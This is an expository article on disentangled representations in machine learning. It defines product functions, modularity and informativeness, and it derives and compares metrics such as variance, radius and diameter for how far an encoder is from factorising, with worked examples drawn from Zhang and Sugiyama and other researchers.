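# Disentangled representations as product maps: definitions and metrics

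## Generative factors, codes and what it means for a map to factorise

In machine learning, a representation is a list of numbers that a model computes from raw data, such as the pixels of an image, for later tasks to use in place of the data. Researchers call a representation disentangled when it keeps the separate factors behind the data in separate parts of the list. Suppose each image shows one object, and only the object's colour and shape change from image to image. A disentangled representation would have one part that changes only with colour and another that changes only with shape.

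Most researchers accept something like this description but disagree about how to make it exact. Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018) noted in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* that the field had no generally agreed definition, and they proposed one. Zhang and Sugiyama (2023) still found no universally accepted formal definition in *Enriching Disentanglement*.

### Why researchers wanted the factors apart

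In *Representation Learning*, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) made an influential early case for disentangling. They point out that an image results from light sources, the shapes of objects and the materials of surfaces, and that these interact, so each pixel depends on several causes. For example, the shadow of one object can fall across another and create what looks like an edge where no object ends.

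A designer can train features to ignore whatever the task does not need, such as lighting. But the designer often cannot know in advance which variations will matter, and the same features may have to serve several tasks with different needs. Bengio and colleagues concluded that the most robust approach is to disentangle as many factors as possible while discarding as little information as practical. They also expected this to make learning more efficient, since most of what a model learns about one factor should hold across many settings of the others.

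They called it an open question how to turn this aim into a training criterion. The field also had no settled way to check for success. Six years later, Eastwood and Williams (2018) reported in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations* that researchers still mostly judged disentanglement by looking at pictures.

### Factors, observations and codes

A factor is one of the variables that generate the data, such as colour or shape. Let Y₁ be the set of possible colours and Y₂ the set of possible shapes. Their Cartesian product, Y = Y₁ × Y₂, is the set of all ordered pairs (colour, shape). With two colours and two shapes, Y has four members: red square, red circle, blue square and blue circle.

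A generator g turns each combination in Y into an observation, here an image, in a set X. In benchmark datasets, g is a program. Eastwood and Williams, for example, rendered 200,000 64×64-pixel images of a teapot from five factors: two pose angles and the amounts of red, green and blue. For photographs, g is unknown and serves as an idealisation of the process that produced the picture. In *A Category-theoretical Meta-analysis of Definitions of Disentanglement* (2023), Zhang and Sugiyama call g an "entangling process" because they assume no structure in X. They do assume that g never sends two different combinations to the same image. If it did, no encoder could tell the two combinations apart.

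The model learns the encoder f, which maps an image to two codes, one from a set Z₁ and one from a set Z₂. Its output therefore lies in Z = Z₁ × Z₂. A code can be a single number or a vector.

Composing g and f gives the factor-to-code map m(y) = f(g(y)), which takes a colour and a shape and returns the codes of the resulting image. Most of the definitions concern m rather than f, because an image has no separate variable for colour, and we can only ask whether the first code depends on colour alone if colour is an input. Encoders are often trained on unlabelled images, but evaluating m requires the true factor values.

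### Product functions

Any function with two outputs is a pair of functions, m = (m₁, m₂), where m₁ gives the first code and m₂ the second. That much comes free with every two-part encoder, and it separates nothing, because m₁ and m₂ may each depend on both colour and shape. A product function satisfies a stronger condition: its first output depends only on the first input and its second output only on the second. In symbols, there must be a function m₁₁ from Y₁ to Z₁ and a function m₂₂ from Y₂ to Z₂ such that

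m(y₁, y₂) = (m₁₁(y₁), m₂₂(y₂)) for every y₁ in Y₁ and y₂ in Y₂.

A map factorises if it is a product function. This definition extends to any number of factors.

Zhang and Sugiyama illustrate it with two maps from a pair of binary factors to a pair of numbers. The first factor could be colour (0 for red, 1 for blue) and the second shape (0 for square, 1 for circle). The letters a, b, c and d stand for any real numbers.

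| Factors (y₁, y₂) | Codes under m | Codes under m′ |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) red square | (1, 2) | (a, c) |
| (0, 1) red circle | (3, 4) | (a, d) |
| (1, 0) blue square | (5, 6) | (b, c) |
| (1, 1) blue circle | (7, 8) | (b, d) |

The map m′ is a product function because its first code depends only on colour (a for red, b for blue) and its second only on shape (c for squares, d for circles). The map m is not a product function. Its first code changes with shape, since a red square gets 1 and a red circle gets 3, and its second changes with colour, since a square gets 2 when red and 6 when blue. In general, we can test whether a map is a product function by holding one factor fixed, varying the other and checking whether the fixed factor's code changes. The size of these changes gives a distance from m to the nearest product function.

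The first code of m equals 1 + 4y₁ + 2y₂, and the second is always one more, so each code depends on both colour and shape. The map m therefore doesn't separate the two factors, but it loses no information. The first code takes a different value for each of the four combinations of colour and shape, so it is enough to recover both.

The example also shows how factorising could reduce the amount to be learned. Specifying an arbitrary map on these four combinations takes eight numbers, while specifying m′ takes four. With ten colours, ten shapes and one number per code, these counts rise to 200 and 20. Anyone who knows that m′ is a product function and has seen its codes for the red square and the blue circle can work out the codes for the other two objects.

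But the saving depends on that prior knowledge. On the red square and the blue circle, m gives (1, 2) and (7, 8), which are consistent with a product function. We can tell that m is not one only by checking the mixed cases, the red circle and the blue square.

As written, the definition also ties the first code to the first factor. An encoder that put shape first and colour second would fail it, although it would be just as useful. Many authors accept reordered codes. For Eastwood and Williams, the ideal code is the list of factors, in any order and on any scale. In their category-theoretical paper, Zhang and Sugiyama assume that there are as many codes as factors and that we know in advance which part of the output is which code.

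### Two meanings of "independent"

Researchers often describe the factors as independent, which can mean either of two different conditions. Bengio and colleagues wrote that factors tend to "change independently of each other in the input distribution", which could refer to either.

In the first meaning, every value of one factor can occur with every value of the other, so the possible combinations make up the whole Cartesian product. The second meaning is statistical independence. The probability of each combination equals the product of the separate probabilities, p(y₁, y₂) = p(y₁)p(y₂), so knowing the colour doesn't help predict the shape.

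Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022) state the first condition formally in *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*. The support of a distribution is the set of values with probability above zero. They call it factorised when it equals the Cartesian product of the supports of the individual factors. Their example is a set of animal pictures in which cows mostly stand on grass and camels mostly on sand. The probabilities below are invented to fit this example.

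| | Grass | Sand | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Camel | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

All four combinations occur, so animal and ground vary freely. But they are far from statistically independent, which would require 0.25 in every cell. Seeing grass raises the probability of a cow from 0.50 to 0.90. Statistical independence does imply that the factors vary freely, because each cell is then a product of two positive totals and cannot be zero.

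A common cause can produce this pattern without either factor acting on the other. Wang and Jordan (2021), in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, give the example of an animal's genes, which influence both its fur colour and its number of legs. They also plotted pairs of factors from dSprites, a benchmark of simple shapes, before and after selecting images to make the factors correlated. In both cases the points filled a rectangle, as they do when factors vary freely. Factors do not vary freely in another of their examples, where the background cannot be the sea if the image shows a rabbit, so the possible combinations do not form a full Cartesian product.

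Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2020) say in *Measuring Disentanglement* that the factors in a disentangled representation should be both conceptually independent, as the type of a fruit and its colour are, and statistically independent, though they admit that this rarely holds in real datasets. The definition of a product function requires only conceptual independence, because it treats Y as a full Cartesian product and contains no probabilities.

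An encoder can separate the factors perfectly and still produce correlated codes. Suppose an encoder for the animal pictures gives exactly the codes of m′, with a and b for the two animals and c and d for the two grounds, all four numbers different. Then 45 per cent of the pictures will have codes (a, c) and only 5 per cent (a, d), so the codes are as strongly correlated as the animals and the grounds. A training method that pushes codes towards statistical independence would push this encoder away from the correct solution.

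Roth and colleagues argue that standard disentanglement methods conflate disentangled codes with statistically independent ones. These methods build on variational autoencoders, which are networks that compress data into a few codes and then reconstruct it. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) raise a similar concern about language models in *From Isolation to Entanglement*. They object that researchers usually evaluate the features they extract from these models one concept at a time, "under implicit independence assumptions". Their test uses sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject domain, and they vary how strongly two of these correlate, for example by changing how often positive sentiment occurs in sentences about science.

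### Three properties under several names

Being a product function is only one of the things that researchers want from m. Three requirements recur, and their names are a nuisance.

Modularity requires each code to depend on at most one factor. The term comes from *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss* (Ridgeway and Mozer, 2018). Eastwood and Williams, working independently at about the same time, called the same requirement "disentanglement", so in their scheme a representation can be perfectly disentangled and still lack the other two properties.

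Informativeness requires that one can recover the factors from the codes. Ridgeway and Mozer call this "explicitness" and also require the recovery to be simple, for instance linear. Carbonneau and colleagues use "explicitness" for complete recovery in any form. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) keeps informativeness and adds explicitness as a separate score for how easy the codes are to use.

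Compactness requires that only one code carry each factor; Eastwood and Williams call it "completeness".

Neither of the first two properties implies the other. The map m is informative but not modular. An encoder that gives every image the same codes is modular, since its codes don't depend on any factor, but it is not informative. The map m′ has both properties if a differs from b and c differs from d.

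Compactness is the contested property. Ridgeway and Mozer would leave it out of the definition of disentanglement, using an angle as their counterexample. A single number from 0 to 360 degrees places 359 and 1 far apart, although the two orientations are almost the same. The pair (sin θ, cos θ) keeps them close but uses two numbers for one factor. This objection applies only if a code must be a single number, because if a code may be a vector, the pair counts as one code and satisfies compactness.

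In trained networks, a representation can have some of these properties without the others. Mueller and colleagues examined sparse autoencoders, which re-express a network's internal activity as a long list of features, with only a few active at a time. Most features tracked a single concept, and a simple classifier could recover every concept almost perfectly. But each concept was spread over several features, generally about ten. The features were therefore close to modular and informative, but well short of compact.

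### Four places to look for the product

Researchers have looked for product structure in four places. The first is the function m itself, as above. The second is the symmetries of the data, which are changes that alter one aspect of a scene and leave the rest alone. Higgins and colleagues use the example of an object that moves about a grid and changes colour, and require that a change of colour affect only the colour part of the representation. The third is the joint distribution of the codes, which should equal the product of the distributions of the single codes. The fourth is prediction. Eastwood and Williams train a regressor to predict each factor from the codes, then examine which codes it relies on. Zhang and Sugiyama use category theory to treat function, symmetry and distribution as versions of a product, but find that the product behaves differently for probabilities. The component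 functions m₁ and m₂ determine m, but separate distributions do not determine a joint one. For example, the totals in the table of cows and camels are all 0.50, and they would be the same if every cell were 0.25.

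## Disentanglement as a property of the function from factors to codes

In their category-theoretical paper, Zhang and Sugiyama argue that two conditions on the map m itself should together define disentanglement. Modularity requires m to be a product function. Informativeness requires m to have a left inverse, which is a decoder h that takes codes back to factors, with h(m(y)) = y for every combination y in Y. Such a decoder exists exactly when m never gives two different combinations the same codes. Since h can be arbitrarily complicated, informativeness is weaker than the simple recovery that Ridgeway and Mozer ask for.

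The proposal has the advantage of leaving the form of the codes open. The colour code can be a wavelength, a word or a vector, as long as it depends only on colour and differs between colours. Zhang and Sugiyama also consider requiring the encoder to invert the generator exactly, but reject this because the codes would then have to equal the factors, which are often unknown during training.

The definition contains no probabilities, so whether an encoder satisfies it does not depend on the mix of pictures in the dataset. Zhang and Sugiyama point out a weakness in definitions based on mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. These definitions treat the distribution of the factors as fixed, but it may differ between training and test data. For example, if the pictures were balanced so that cows and camels appeared equally often on each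 type of ground, the code for the ground would no longer carry information about the animal, even though the encoder had not changed.

### What the definition assumes

Zhang and Sugiyama assume that every combination of factors is possible, that the generator is injective (it never gives two combinations the same image), that there are as many codes as factors, and that we know which code belongs to which factor. Injectivity would fail if the factors were shape and orientation and the shapes included a circle, which looks the same at every angle. No encoder could recover the circle's orientation, so every encoder would fail the definition because of the choice of factors.

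A code can be a vector, so requiring as many codes as factors is less strict than it sounds. *Disentangled Representations for Causal Cognition* (2024), which adopts the definition with this requirement to study how animals and machines understand causes, allows more codes than factors. When there are fewer codes than factors, it allows approximations.

The known assignment of codes to factors turns out to be the most awkward of the four assumptions.

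### Two equivalent forms of modularity

The definition of a product function asks for component functions m₁₁ and m₂₂ whose product is m. The second form of the definition does not mention component functions. Call the set of all combinations that share one value of one factor a slice, so that all red objects form one slice and all squares another. The map m is modular if the first code is constant on every colour slice and the second is constant on every shape slice:

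m₁(y₁, y₂) = m₁(y₁, y₂′) and m₂(y₁, y₂) = m₂(y₁′, y₂), for all colours y₁, y₁′ and all shapes y₂, y₂′.

One direction of the proof is immediate. If the component functions exist, then m₁(y₁, y₂) and m₁(y₁, y₂′) both equal m₁₁(y₁), so the first code is constant on colour slices. The second code is constant on shape slices for the same reason.

For the other direction, suppose that the codes are constant on their slices. We have to produce the component functions. Pick any shape as a reference, say the square, and define m₁₁(y₁) = m₁(y₁, square). Any object (y₁, y₂) lies in the same colour slice as (y₁, square), so its first code is

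m₁(y₁, y₂) = m₁(y₁, square) = m₁₁(y₁),

which depends only on colour. A reference colour gives m₂₂ in the same way, and m is the product of the two. Another reference would have given the same functions. Since every combination is possible, the reference shape occurs in every colour.

Zhang and Sugiyama state the second form using currying, which turns a function of two inputs into a function that takes one input and returns a function of the other. In the running example, fixing the shape turns the first code into a table from colours to codes, and the curried function maps each shape to its table. Under m, the table is "red 1, blue 5" for squares and "red 3, blue 7" for circles, so the curried function is not constant. Under m′, the table is "red a, blue b" for both shapes, so it is constant. Fixing the colour gives the tables for the second code, which are "square 2, circle 4" and "square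 6, circle 8" under m, and "square c, circle d" for both colours under m′. So m′ passes and m fails on both codes.

Only the second form can serve as a test. The first requires that suitable component functions exist, and when codes are real numbers there are infinitely many candidates, so we can't rule them out one by one. The second refers only to values of m, which we can compute. With ten colours and ten shapes, we compare each object's first code with that of the reference object in its slice. This takes nine comparisons in each of ten slices, which makes 90 for the first code and 180 for both. A single mismatch shows that m is not modular. If a factor is continuous, a finite sample can still refute modularity but cannot prove it.

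Zhang and Sugiyama point out in *Enriching Disentanglement* that we can run the test if we know which images share a colour and which share a shape, even if we don't know what the colours are.

A test of disentanglement needs to cover every code. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (2019) distinguishes two properties of a single factor. Consistency means that the factor's code stays the same when the other factors vary. Restrictiveness means that changing the factor does not change the other codes. Neither implies the other, so the shape code may change with colour even if the colour code does not change with shape. But if either property holds for every factor, the representation is fully disentangled.

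### What each condition excludes

Zhang and Sugiyama illustrate the conditions with four simple encoders. In the table, a modular decoder is itself a product function, so it recovers each factor from that factor's own code. The rotated codes require numerical factors, such as an object's horizontal and vertical position.

| Encoder | First code | Second code | Modular | Informative | Has a modular decoder |
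|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | yes | no | no |
| Rotated by 45° | (y₁ − y₂)/√2 | (y₁ + y₂)/√2 | no | yes | no |
| Duplicated | (y₁, y₂) | (y₁, y₂) | no | yes | yes |
| Redundant | (y₁, y₁) | y₂ | yes | yes | yes |

Requiring informativeness rules out the constant encoder, which is modular but useless. The rotated codes are informative, since rotating back by 45° recovers both positions, so ruling them out requires modularity. They are not modular because moving an object from (0, 0) to (0, 1) changes the first code from 0 to about −0.71, even though its horizontal position stays the same.

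This verdict depends on the choice of factors. If we had described the object's position by its distance along the two diagonals, the rotated codes would be modular and the ordinary coordinates would not. The definition takes the factors as given, so it gives no reason to prefer either description. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, discuss a similar case, in which the position of a ball on a field can be given by horizontal and vertical coordinates or by distance and angle. They prefer the coordinates whose values can occur in every combination. On a rectangular field these are the horizontal and vertical ones, because the ball can be furthest from the centre only in the direction of a corner. This turns Zhang and Sugiyama's first assumption into a rule for choosing factors. On a round field, however, the same rule would seem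 to favour distance and angle.

### Why a modular decoder comes free

A modular and informative encoder always has a modular decoder. To prove this, let h be any decoder for a modular encoder m, even one that mixes the codes, and let s be a reference shape. Let h₁₁(z₁) be the colour that h returns for (z₁, m₂₂(s)).

For any colour y₁, the pair (m₁₁(y₁), m₂₂(s)) equals m(y₁, s), because m is a product function. The decoder h maps this pair back to (y₁, s), so h₁₁ recovers the colour y₁ from the first code alone. In the same way, fixing a reference colour gives a function h₂₂ that recovers shape from the second code. The product of h₁₁ and h₂₂ is a modular decoder.

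A program that needs only colour can therefore keep the first code and discard the rest. The theorem also explains why Zhang and Sugiyama can leave compactness out of their definition. They want to avoid a code from which one can recover another code's factor, and modularity already excludes that. They regard a code made of several numbers as more or less harmless. *Disentangled Representations for Causal Cognition* lists a modular decoder as a separate requirement, which the theorem makes unnecessary.

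The converse is false. Each of the duplicated codes is a full copy of the factors, so a decoder can read colour from the first and shape from the second, but both codes change when either factor changes.

The map m from the running example is a less obvious case. Its first code is 1 or 3 for red objects and 5 or 7 for blue ones. Its second code is 2 or 6 for squares and 4 or 8 for circles. So m also has a modular decoder, even though it fails modularity on both codes.

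This failure matters even though each code still reveals its factor, because a classifier trained on some combinations of factors may fail on others. Suppose we train a colour classifier on the first code using only squares. Under m, it learns that 1 means red and 5 means blue, but a red circle has the code 3, which was not in the training data. Under m′, red circles and red squares have the same code, a. A modular decoder ensures that we can recover a factor from its code once we have seen enough examples, but only a modular encoder ensures that the code stays the same when other factors change.

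Zhang and Sugiyama consider a repair that forbids any code from which one could recover another code's factor. They object that this is even harder to verify than the existence of component functions, because we would have to show that no recovering function exists. The repair is also too weak. If we add triangles to the shapes, the first code could record the colour and whether the object is a circle, while the second records the shape. One can't recover the shape from the first code, because it doesn't distinguish squares from triangles. The encoder therefore meets the repaired condition and has a modular decoder, but its first code still changes when a red square becomes a red circle.

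The redundant codes satisfy both conditions, but some possible codes correspond to no object. The first code always contains the same colour twice, so no object has the code (red, blue). This is harmless to someone who only reads the codes, but it matters to someone who edits codes and decodes them to create new images. For that use, Zhang and Sugiyama would add the condition that every possible code come from some factor combination. Ridgeway and Mozer's pair (sin θ, cos θ) raises the same issue, since only points on the unit circle represent an angle. The pair meets the extra condition if we take the circle, rather than the whole plane, as the set of codes.

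### Beyond ordinary functions

None of these proofs needed category theory, which describes mathematical objects by the maps between them and how those maps combine. In category theory, a product is any object for which a map into it amounts to a pair of maps, one into each part. Zhang and Sugiyama state modularity and informativeness using only products, composition and identity maps, so they can restate the definition for other kinds of map and see where it fails.

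The product behaves the same way for equivariant maps, which respect symmetries such as shifting an object, and the equivariant version of the definition includes that of Higgins and colleagues as a special case. *Disentangling Hyperedges through the Lens of Category Theory* (2025) uses a product of maps, one for each factor, for data in which a link can join more than two items.

The meaning of "product" changes for relations, which can link one combination of factors to several results or to none. This is useful when some factors have no labels. Suppose an encoder gives a red square either the codes (a, c) or the codes (b, d). Listing the possible values of each code separately gives a or b for the first and c or d for the second, but loses the fact that a never occurs with d. A pair of relations, one for each code, therefore no longer determines the whole relation. Random maps have the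 same problem with probabilities, so Zhang and Sugiyama require the codes to be independent given the factors before defining modularity.

### Which code belongs to which factor

If we swap the two codes of m′, the result is no longer a product function, although each code still depends on exactly one factor. Similarly, rotating positions by 90° gives the codes (−y₂, y₁), which separate the two factors perfectly. Oddly, these codes fail the definition, just as the mixed codes from a 45° rotation do.

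Zhang and Sugiyama encountered this in their experiments in *Enriching Disentanglement*. They took three factors with eleven values each and built encoders by hand, including one that only reordered the factors and one that mixed them by a random rotation. On five modularity scores derived from their definition, where 1 is perfect, the reordered codes scored between 0.05 and 0.74 and never higher than the rotated ones. On Eastwood and Williams's modularity score, the reordered codes got 1.00 and the rotated ones 0.40.

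Most other definitions agree with Eastwood and Williams here. Ridgeway and Mozer group the codes by the factor each depends on, rather than fixing the assignment in advance. *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization* (2021) counts a model as disentangled if it matches the true one up to reordering, and *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (2024) calls this "complete disentanglement". Simon and colleagues allow reordering, as well as rescaling or otherwise relabelling each code separately, because these changes preserve the disentangled structure. For factors with a finite number of values, *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) likewise allows only reordering and relabelling.

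We can relax the definition by requiring only that some reordering of the codes turn m into a product function, instead of requiring the i-th code to depend only on the i-th factor. Suppose that the encoder is informative, that there are n factors and n codes, that each factor has at least two values, and that each code depends on at most one factor. Every factor must affect at least one code, because otherwise no decoder could recover it. This is possible only if each code depends on exactly one factor and no two codes depend on the same one. So there is only one correct order, and we can find it from the codes without assuming it. For each code and each factor, we check whether the code is constant when that factor is fixed. With ten factors, this takes 100 checks, far fewer than the 3,628,800 possible orders of the codes.

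The relaxed definition still excludes the 45° rotation and the duplicated codes, because every code in them depends on both factors. It also excludes an encoder that orders the codes differently in different regions. Suppose an object's horizontal position x lies either between 0 and 1 or between 2 and 3, its vertical position y lies between 0 and 1, and the encoder gives (x, y) for objects on the left and (y, x) for objects on the right. Any small movement along one axis changes only one code, but the first code represents horizontal position on the left and vertical position on the right. *Interaction Asymmetry* (2024) distinguishes this local kind of disentanglement from the global kind, which a fixed product function has. *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (2023) proves that when the local responses vary continuously, the order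 cannot change if an unbroken path joins any two points. That guarantee does not apply here because no such path crosses the gap between x = 1 and x = 2.

Definitions differ more when the codes outnumber the factors. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, require only that some of the codes recover the chosen factors. An encoder with one code for colour, one for shape and a third that mixes the two would meet this requirement but fail Ridgeway and Mozer's condition, because the third code depends on both factors.

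Assigning parts of a code to factors remains a problem when the code is only roughly modular. In *Enriching Disentanglement*, Zhang and Sugiyama give the example of a model that produces three numbers for two factors. The middle number could belong with the first or the third, and they leave open how to choose the better grouping without trying them all. When they evaluated trained networks, they used linear projections to find the most informative representation of each factor, so their results depend on the choice of projections as well as on the encoder.

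## Measuring how far a function is from a product function

The definition of modularity is binary. An encoder whose colour code shifts by a millionth when the shape changes fails it, and so does an encoder with random codes. Trained networks rarely satisfy the definition exactly, so we need a number that is zero for product functions and positive for all others. In *Enriching Disentanglement*, Zhang and Sugiyama obtain such numbers by translating the logical definition piece by piece.

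Machine learning already turns the definition of equality between functions into a metric. Two functions f and g are equal if f(x) = g(x) for every input x. To measure how far a trained model f is from the correct function g, we replace the equals sign with an error d(f(x), g(x)) and "for every" with a sum over all inputs.

### Translating logic into numbers

Zhang and Sugiyama extend this to the rest of the logical vocabulary. Each statement gets a number from 0 to infinity, where 0 means true and any positive number means false. In the table, p and q are the numbers for the statements P and Q.

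| Logic | Number | Zero exactly when |
|---|---|---|
| a equals b | distance d(a, b) | a and b are equal |
| P and Q | p + q | both p and q are zero |
| P or Q | the smaller of p and q | at least one of them is zero |
| for all | aggregator, such as maximum, sum, mean or mean square | every value is zero |
| there exists | infimum (greatest lower bound) | some value is zero, or values come arbitrarily close to it |
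| P implies Q | truncated subtraction, max(q − p, 0) | q is no larger than p |

The distance only needs to be zero between equal elements and positive between different ones. It can violate the triangle inequality, so a squared distance qualifies. An aggregator may return zero only if all its inputs are zero. This rules out the median, which is 0 for the errors 0, 0 and 5, and the range, which is 0 for the errors 3, 3 and 3.

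Other translations would work too. Zhang and Sugiyama also consider translating "and" as the larger of p and q, or as √(p² + q²), since each is zero only if both p and q are. The choice doesn't affect which encoders count as perfect, but it can affect how badly the others score.

### When zero means true

Suppose this procedure turns a property of encoders into a number. According to Theorem 1 of Zhang and Sugiyama, an encoder has the property if its number is zero. The converse also holds if the definition contains no implication.

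A sum is zero exactly when both of its parts are, just as "P and Q" is true exactly when both statements are. The same correspondence holds for the other operations except implication, so it also holds for longer definitions that combine them.

Implication has no exact continuous translation. "P implies Q" is false only if P is true and Q is false, so an exact translation would have to be positive when p = 0 and q > 0, and zero otherwise. When q is fixed at 1 and p shrinks towards 0, this translation stays at 0 for every positive p, then jumps to a positive value at p = 0. The jump is a problem because gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, reduces the error by following its slope, and a jump gives it no slope to follow.

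Truncated subtraction is continuous, but only one direction of the theorem holds for it. If p = 0 and q > 0, it gives q, so a false implication always gets a positive number. Some true implications also get a positive number. For example, if p = 1 and q = 3, the result is 2, even though "P implies Q" is true because P is false.

The theorem can fail when an infimum is zero but no single value is. For example, "some positive number equals zero" is false, but it translates to 0 because positive numbers come arbitrarily close to zero. The theorem can also fail when one implication is the condition of another. Take "if (x = 0 implies x = 5), then x = 2" at x = 1. The part in brackets is true because x is not 0, and the conclusion is false because x is not 2, so the whole statement is false. But the part in brackets translates to |1 − 5| − |1 − 0| = 3, and the whole statement to max(|1 − 2| −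 3, 0) = 0. Neither problem affects the metrics below if the factors have finitely many values and we use ordinary distances.

### Distance to the nearest product function

The map m is a product function if there exist functions m₁₁ and m₂₂ such that m = m₁₁ × m₂₂. In the translation, "there exist" becomes an infimum and the equals sign becomes a distance between functions:

product distance of m = infimum, over all m₁₁ and m₂₂, of d(m, m₁₁ × m₂₂).

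The search for the closest pair of functions can be split into smaller problems. Two pairs of codes are equal if their first codes are equal and their second codes are equal. We replace "and" with a sum, so the distance is an error for the first code plus an error for the second. The value m₁₁(red) affects the error only on red objects, so we can choose it without considering blue ones. For each slice, such as the set of all red objects, we look for the single point that best approximates all the codes in it. With ten colours and ten shapes, there are twenty such problems.

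The best point depends on the aggregator. With the maximum, it is the point that minimises the largest distance to any code in the slice. This is the centre of the smallest sphere that encloses the codes, and the error is the sphere's radius. Exact algorithms can find this sphere. The metric also makes sense for factors with infinitely many values, but its gradient is hard to compute.

When the mean is used to combine distances, the best point is the geometric median, which has the smallest average distance to the codes. For single numbers, this is the ordinary median. For vectors, no exact algorithm exists in general, but convex optimisation gives good approximations.

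With the mean square, the best point is simply the mean of the codes and the error is their variance. Zhang and Sugiyama simplify the product distance to

mean over y₁ of [variance over y₂ of m₁(y₁, y₂)] + mean over y₂ of [variance over y₁ of m₂(y₁, y₂)].

This needs no search and has a simple gradient, so a network can train on it directly. However, squaring gives outliers more weight.

For the running example, the slices and their errors are as follows.

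| Slice | Code | Values | Mean | Radius | Variance | Diameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | first | 1, 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Blue | first | 5, 7 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Squares | second | 2, 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Circles | second | 4, 8 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The means give the nearest product function, which sends the red square to (2, 4), the red circle to (2, 6), the blue square to (6, 4) and the blue circle to (6, 6). On every object, m differs from this function by 1 in the first code and by 2 in the second. The product distance is therefore 1 + 4 = 5 using the mean square and 1 + 2 = 3 using the radius.

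The mean aggregator also gives 1 + 2 = 3, but its best approximation is not unique. Any number from 1 to 3 has the same average distance to 1 and 3, so any of them works as the value for red.

### Spread within a slice

The other form of modularity requires any two objects in a slice to have the same code for the factor they share. This definition uses only "for all", "and" and equality, so its translation into a metric has no infimum over points to compute. We measure the distance between every pair of codes in each slice and aggregate the results.

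Taking the maximum gives the diameter of a slice, which is the largest distance between any two of its codes. For m, the total is 2 + 4 = 6. Taking the mean gives the average distance between pairs of codes. A slice of n objects has n² ordered pairs, including each object paired with itself.

With the mean square, Zhang and Sugiyama state that the result equals the variance, so that both approaches lead to the same metric. Over ordered pairs, it is actually twice the variance. The red slice has the first codes 1 and 3, and the squared distances of its four ordered pairs are 0, 4, 4 and 0. Their mean is 2, while the variance is 1. In general, if U and V are two independent draws from a slice, then

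E(U − V)² = E(U²) − 2E(U)E(V) + E(V²) = 2 Var(U).

The pairwise version for m is thus 2 + 8 = 10 rather than 5. In statistics, *A new paradigm for global sensitivity analysis* (Mazo, 2024) computes the variance from pairs by taking half of each squared distance, which removes this factor of 2.

A factor of two doesn't change rankings made with a single metric, but it does change the scores that Zhang and Sugiyama publish. They convert each distance x into a score e⁻ˣ, so that 1 is perfect, and doubling x squares the score. In their experiment with hand-built encoders, the values of each factor were 0, 0.1, …, 1. When an encoder puts the factors in the wrong order, each code takes all eleven values within a slice where it should be constant. The average distance between two such values, over ordered pairs, is 0.364. The total for three codes is 1.09, which gives a score of 0.34. The published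 score is 0.58, which corresponds to half that distance.

The table compares the five metrics. The time ranges and the judgments of differentiability come from Zhang and Sugiyama, who measured the times on four image datasets. Strictly, the diameter and the mean pairwise distance are not differentiable everywhere. For example, the diameter can have a kink where two pairs tie for the largest distance. These kinks rarely cause problems for gradient descent.

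| Error in a slice | Best approximation | Total for m | Differentiable | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radius | centre of the smallest enclosing sphere | 3 | no | 0.35 to 0.86 |
| Mean distance to the median | geometric median | 3 | no | 2.22 to 9.30 |
| Variance | mean | 5 | yes | at most 0.01 |
| Diameter | none needed | 6 | yes | 0.03 to 0.09 |
| Mean pairwise distance | none needed | 3 | yes | 0.03 to 0.09 |

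Like the exact test, these metrics require only knowing which objects share a factor value. Zhang and Sugiyama repeated their experiment with a random sample of pairs, labelled only as matching or not matching on a factor. Imperfect encoders tended to score slightly higher; for example, the variance score for rotated codes rose from 0.80 to 0.83. The encoders' ranking on the variance metric did not change.

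### The aggregator affects the ranking

All five metrics are zero for exactly the same maps, but they can rank imperfect maps differently. Suppose one slice has five codes at 0 and five at 2, while another has nine at 0 and one at 3. The second slice is worse by radius (1.5 versus 1) but better by variance (0.81 versus 1).

Zhang and Sugiyama found this pattern when they compared four trained variational autoencoders, including β-VAE, on MPI3D, an image benchmark with seven factors. For camera height, β-VAE scored 0.95 on the mean distance to the median, better than the 0.85 to 0.91 of the other three. On the radius it scored 0.34, worse than the others' 0.48 to 0.69. They conclude that β-VAE generally encodes camera height well but has a few outliers. It would therefore suit a user who cares about the average, but not one who needs the code to be reliable for every object.

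They also say that any two of these metrics can rank some pair of slices differently, except the radius and the diameter. Those two always give the same ranking when codes are single numbers, because the diameter is then twice the radius, but they can give different rankings when codes are vectors. For example, three codes at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of 1 have a diameter of 1 and a radius of about 0.58. Two codes 1.1 apart have a larger diameter but a smaller radius, 0.55.

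### Measuring informativeness

A constant encoder has a product distance of zero because its codes never change. Zhang and Sugiyama measure informativeness separately, so that a good score on one property is not mistaken for success on both.

An encoder is informative if there exists a decoder h such that h(m(y)) = y for every combination y. The translation is the error of the best possible decoder:

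infimum, over all h, of the aggregate over y of d(h(m(y)), y).

No implication appears here, so this metric is zero exactly when the encoder is informative. We usually cannot search all decoders, so researchers choose a family, such as linear functions, and train a decoder from it. The metric then becomes an ordinary prediction error.

The choice of family affects the result. The map m is informative, but no linear function of its first codes, 1, 3, 5 and 7, gives the colours 0, 0, 1 and 1. The second code adds no information because it is always one more than the first, so the best linear decoder has a mean squared error of 0.05 for colour and 0.20 for shape. Similarly, when Zhang and Sugiyama used the squares of the factors as codes, the score based on a linear decoder's maximum error was only 0.79, even though taking square roots recovers the factors exactly.

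Informativeness also has a form that involves no decoder: if m(y) = m(y′), then y = y′. This translates to

aggregate over y and y′ of max(d(y, y′) − d(m(y), m(y′)), 0),

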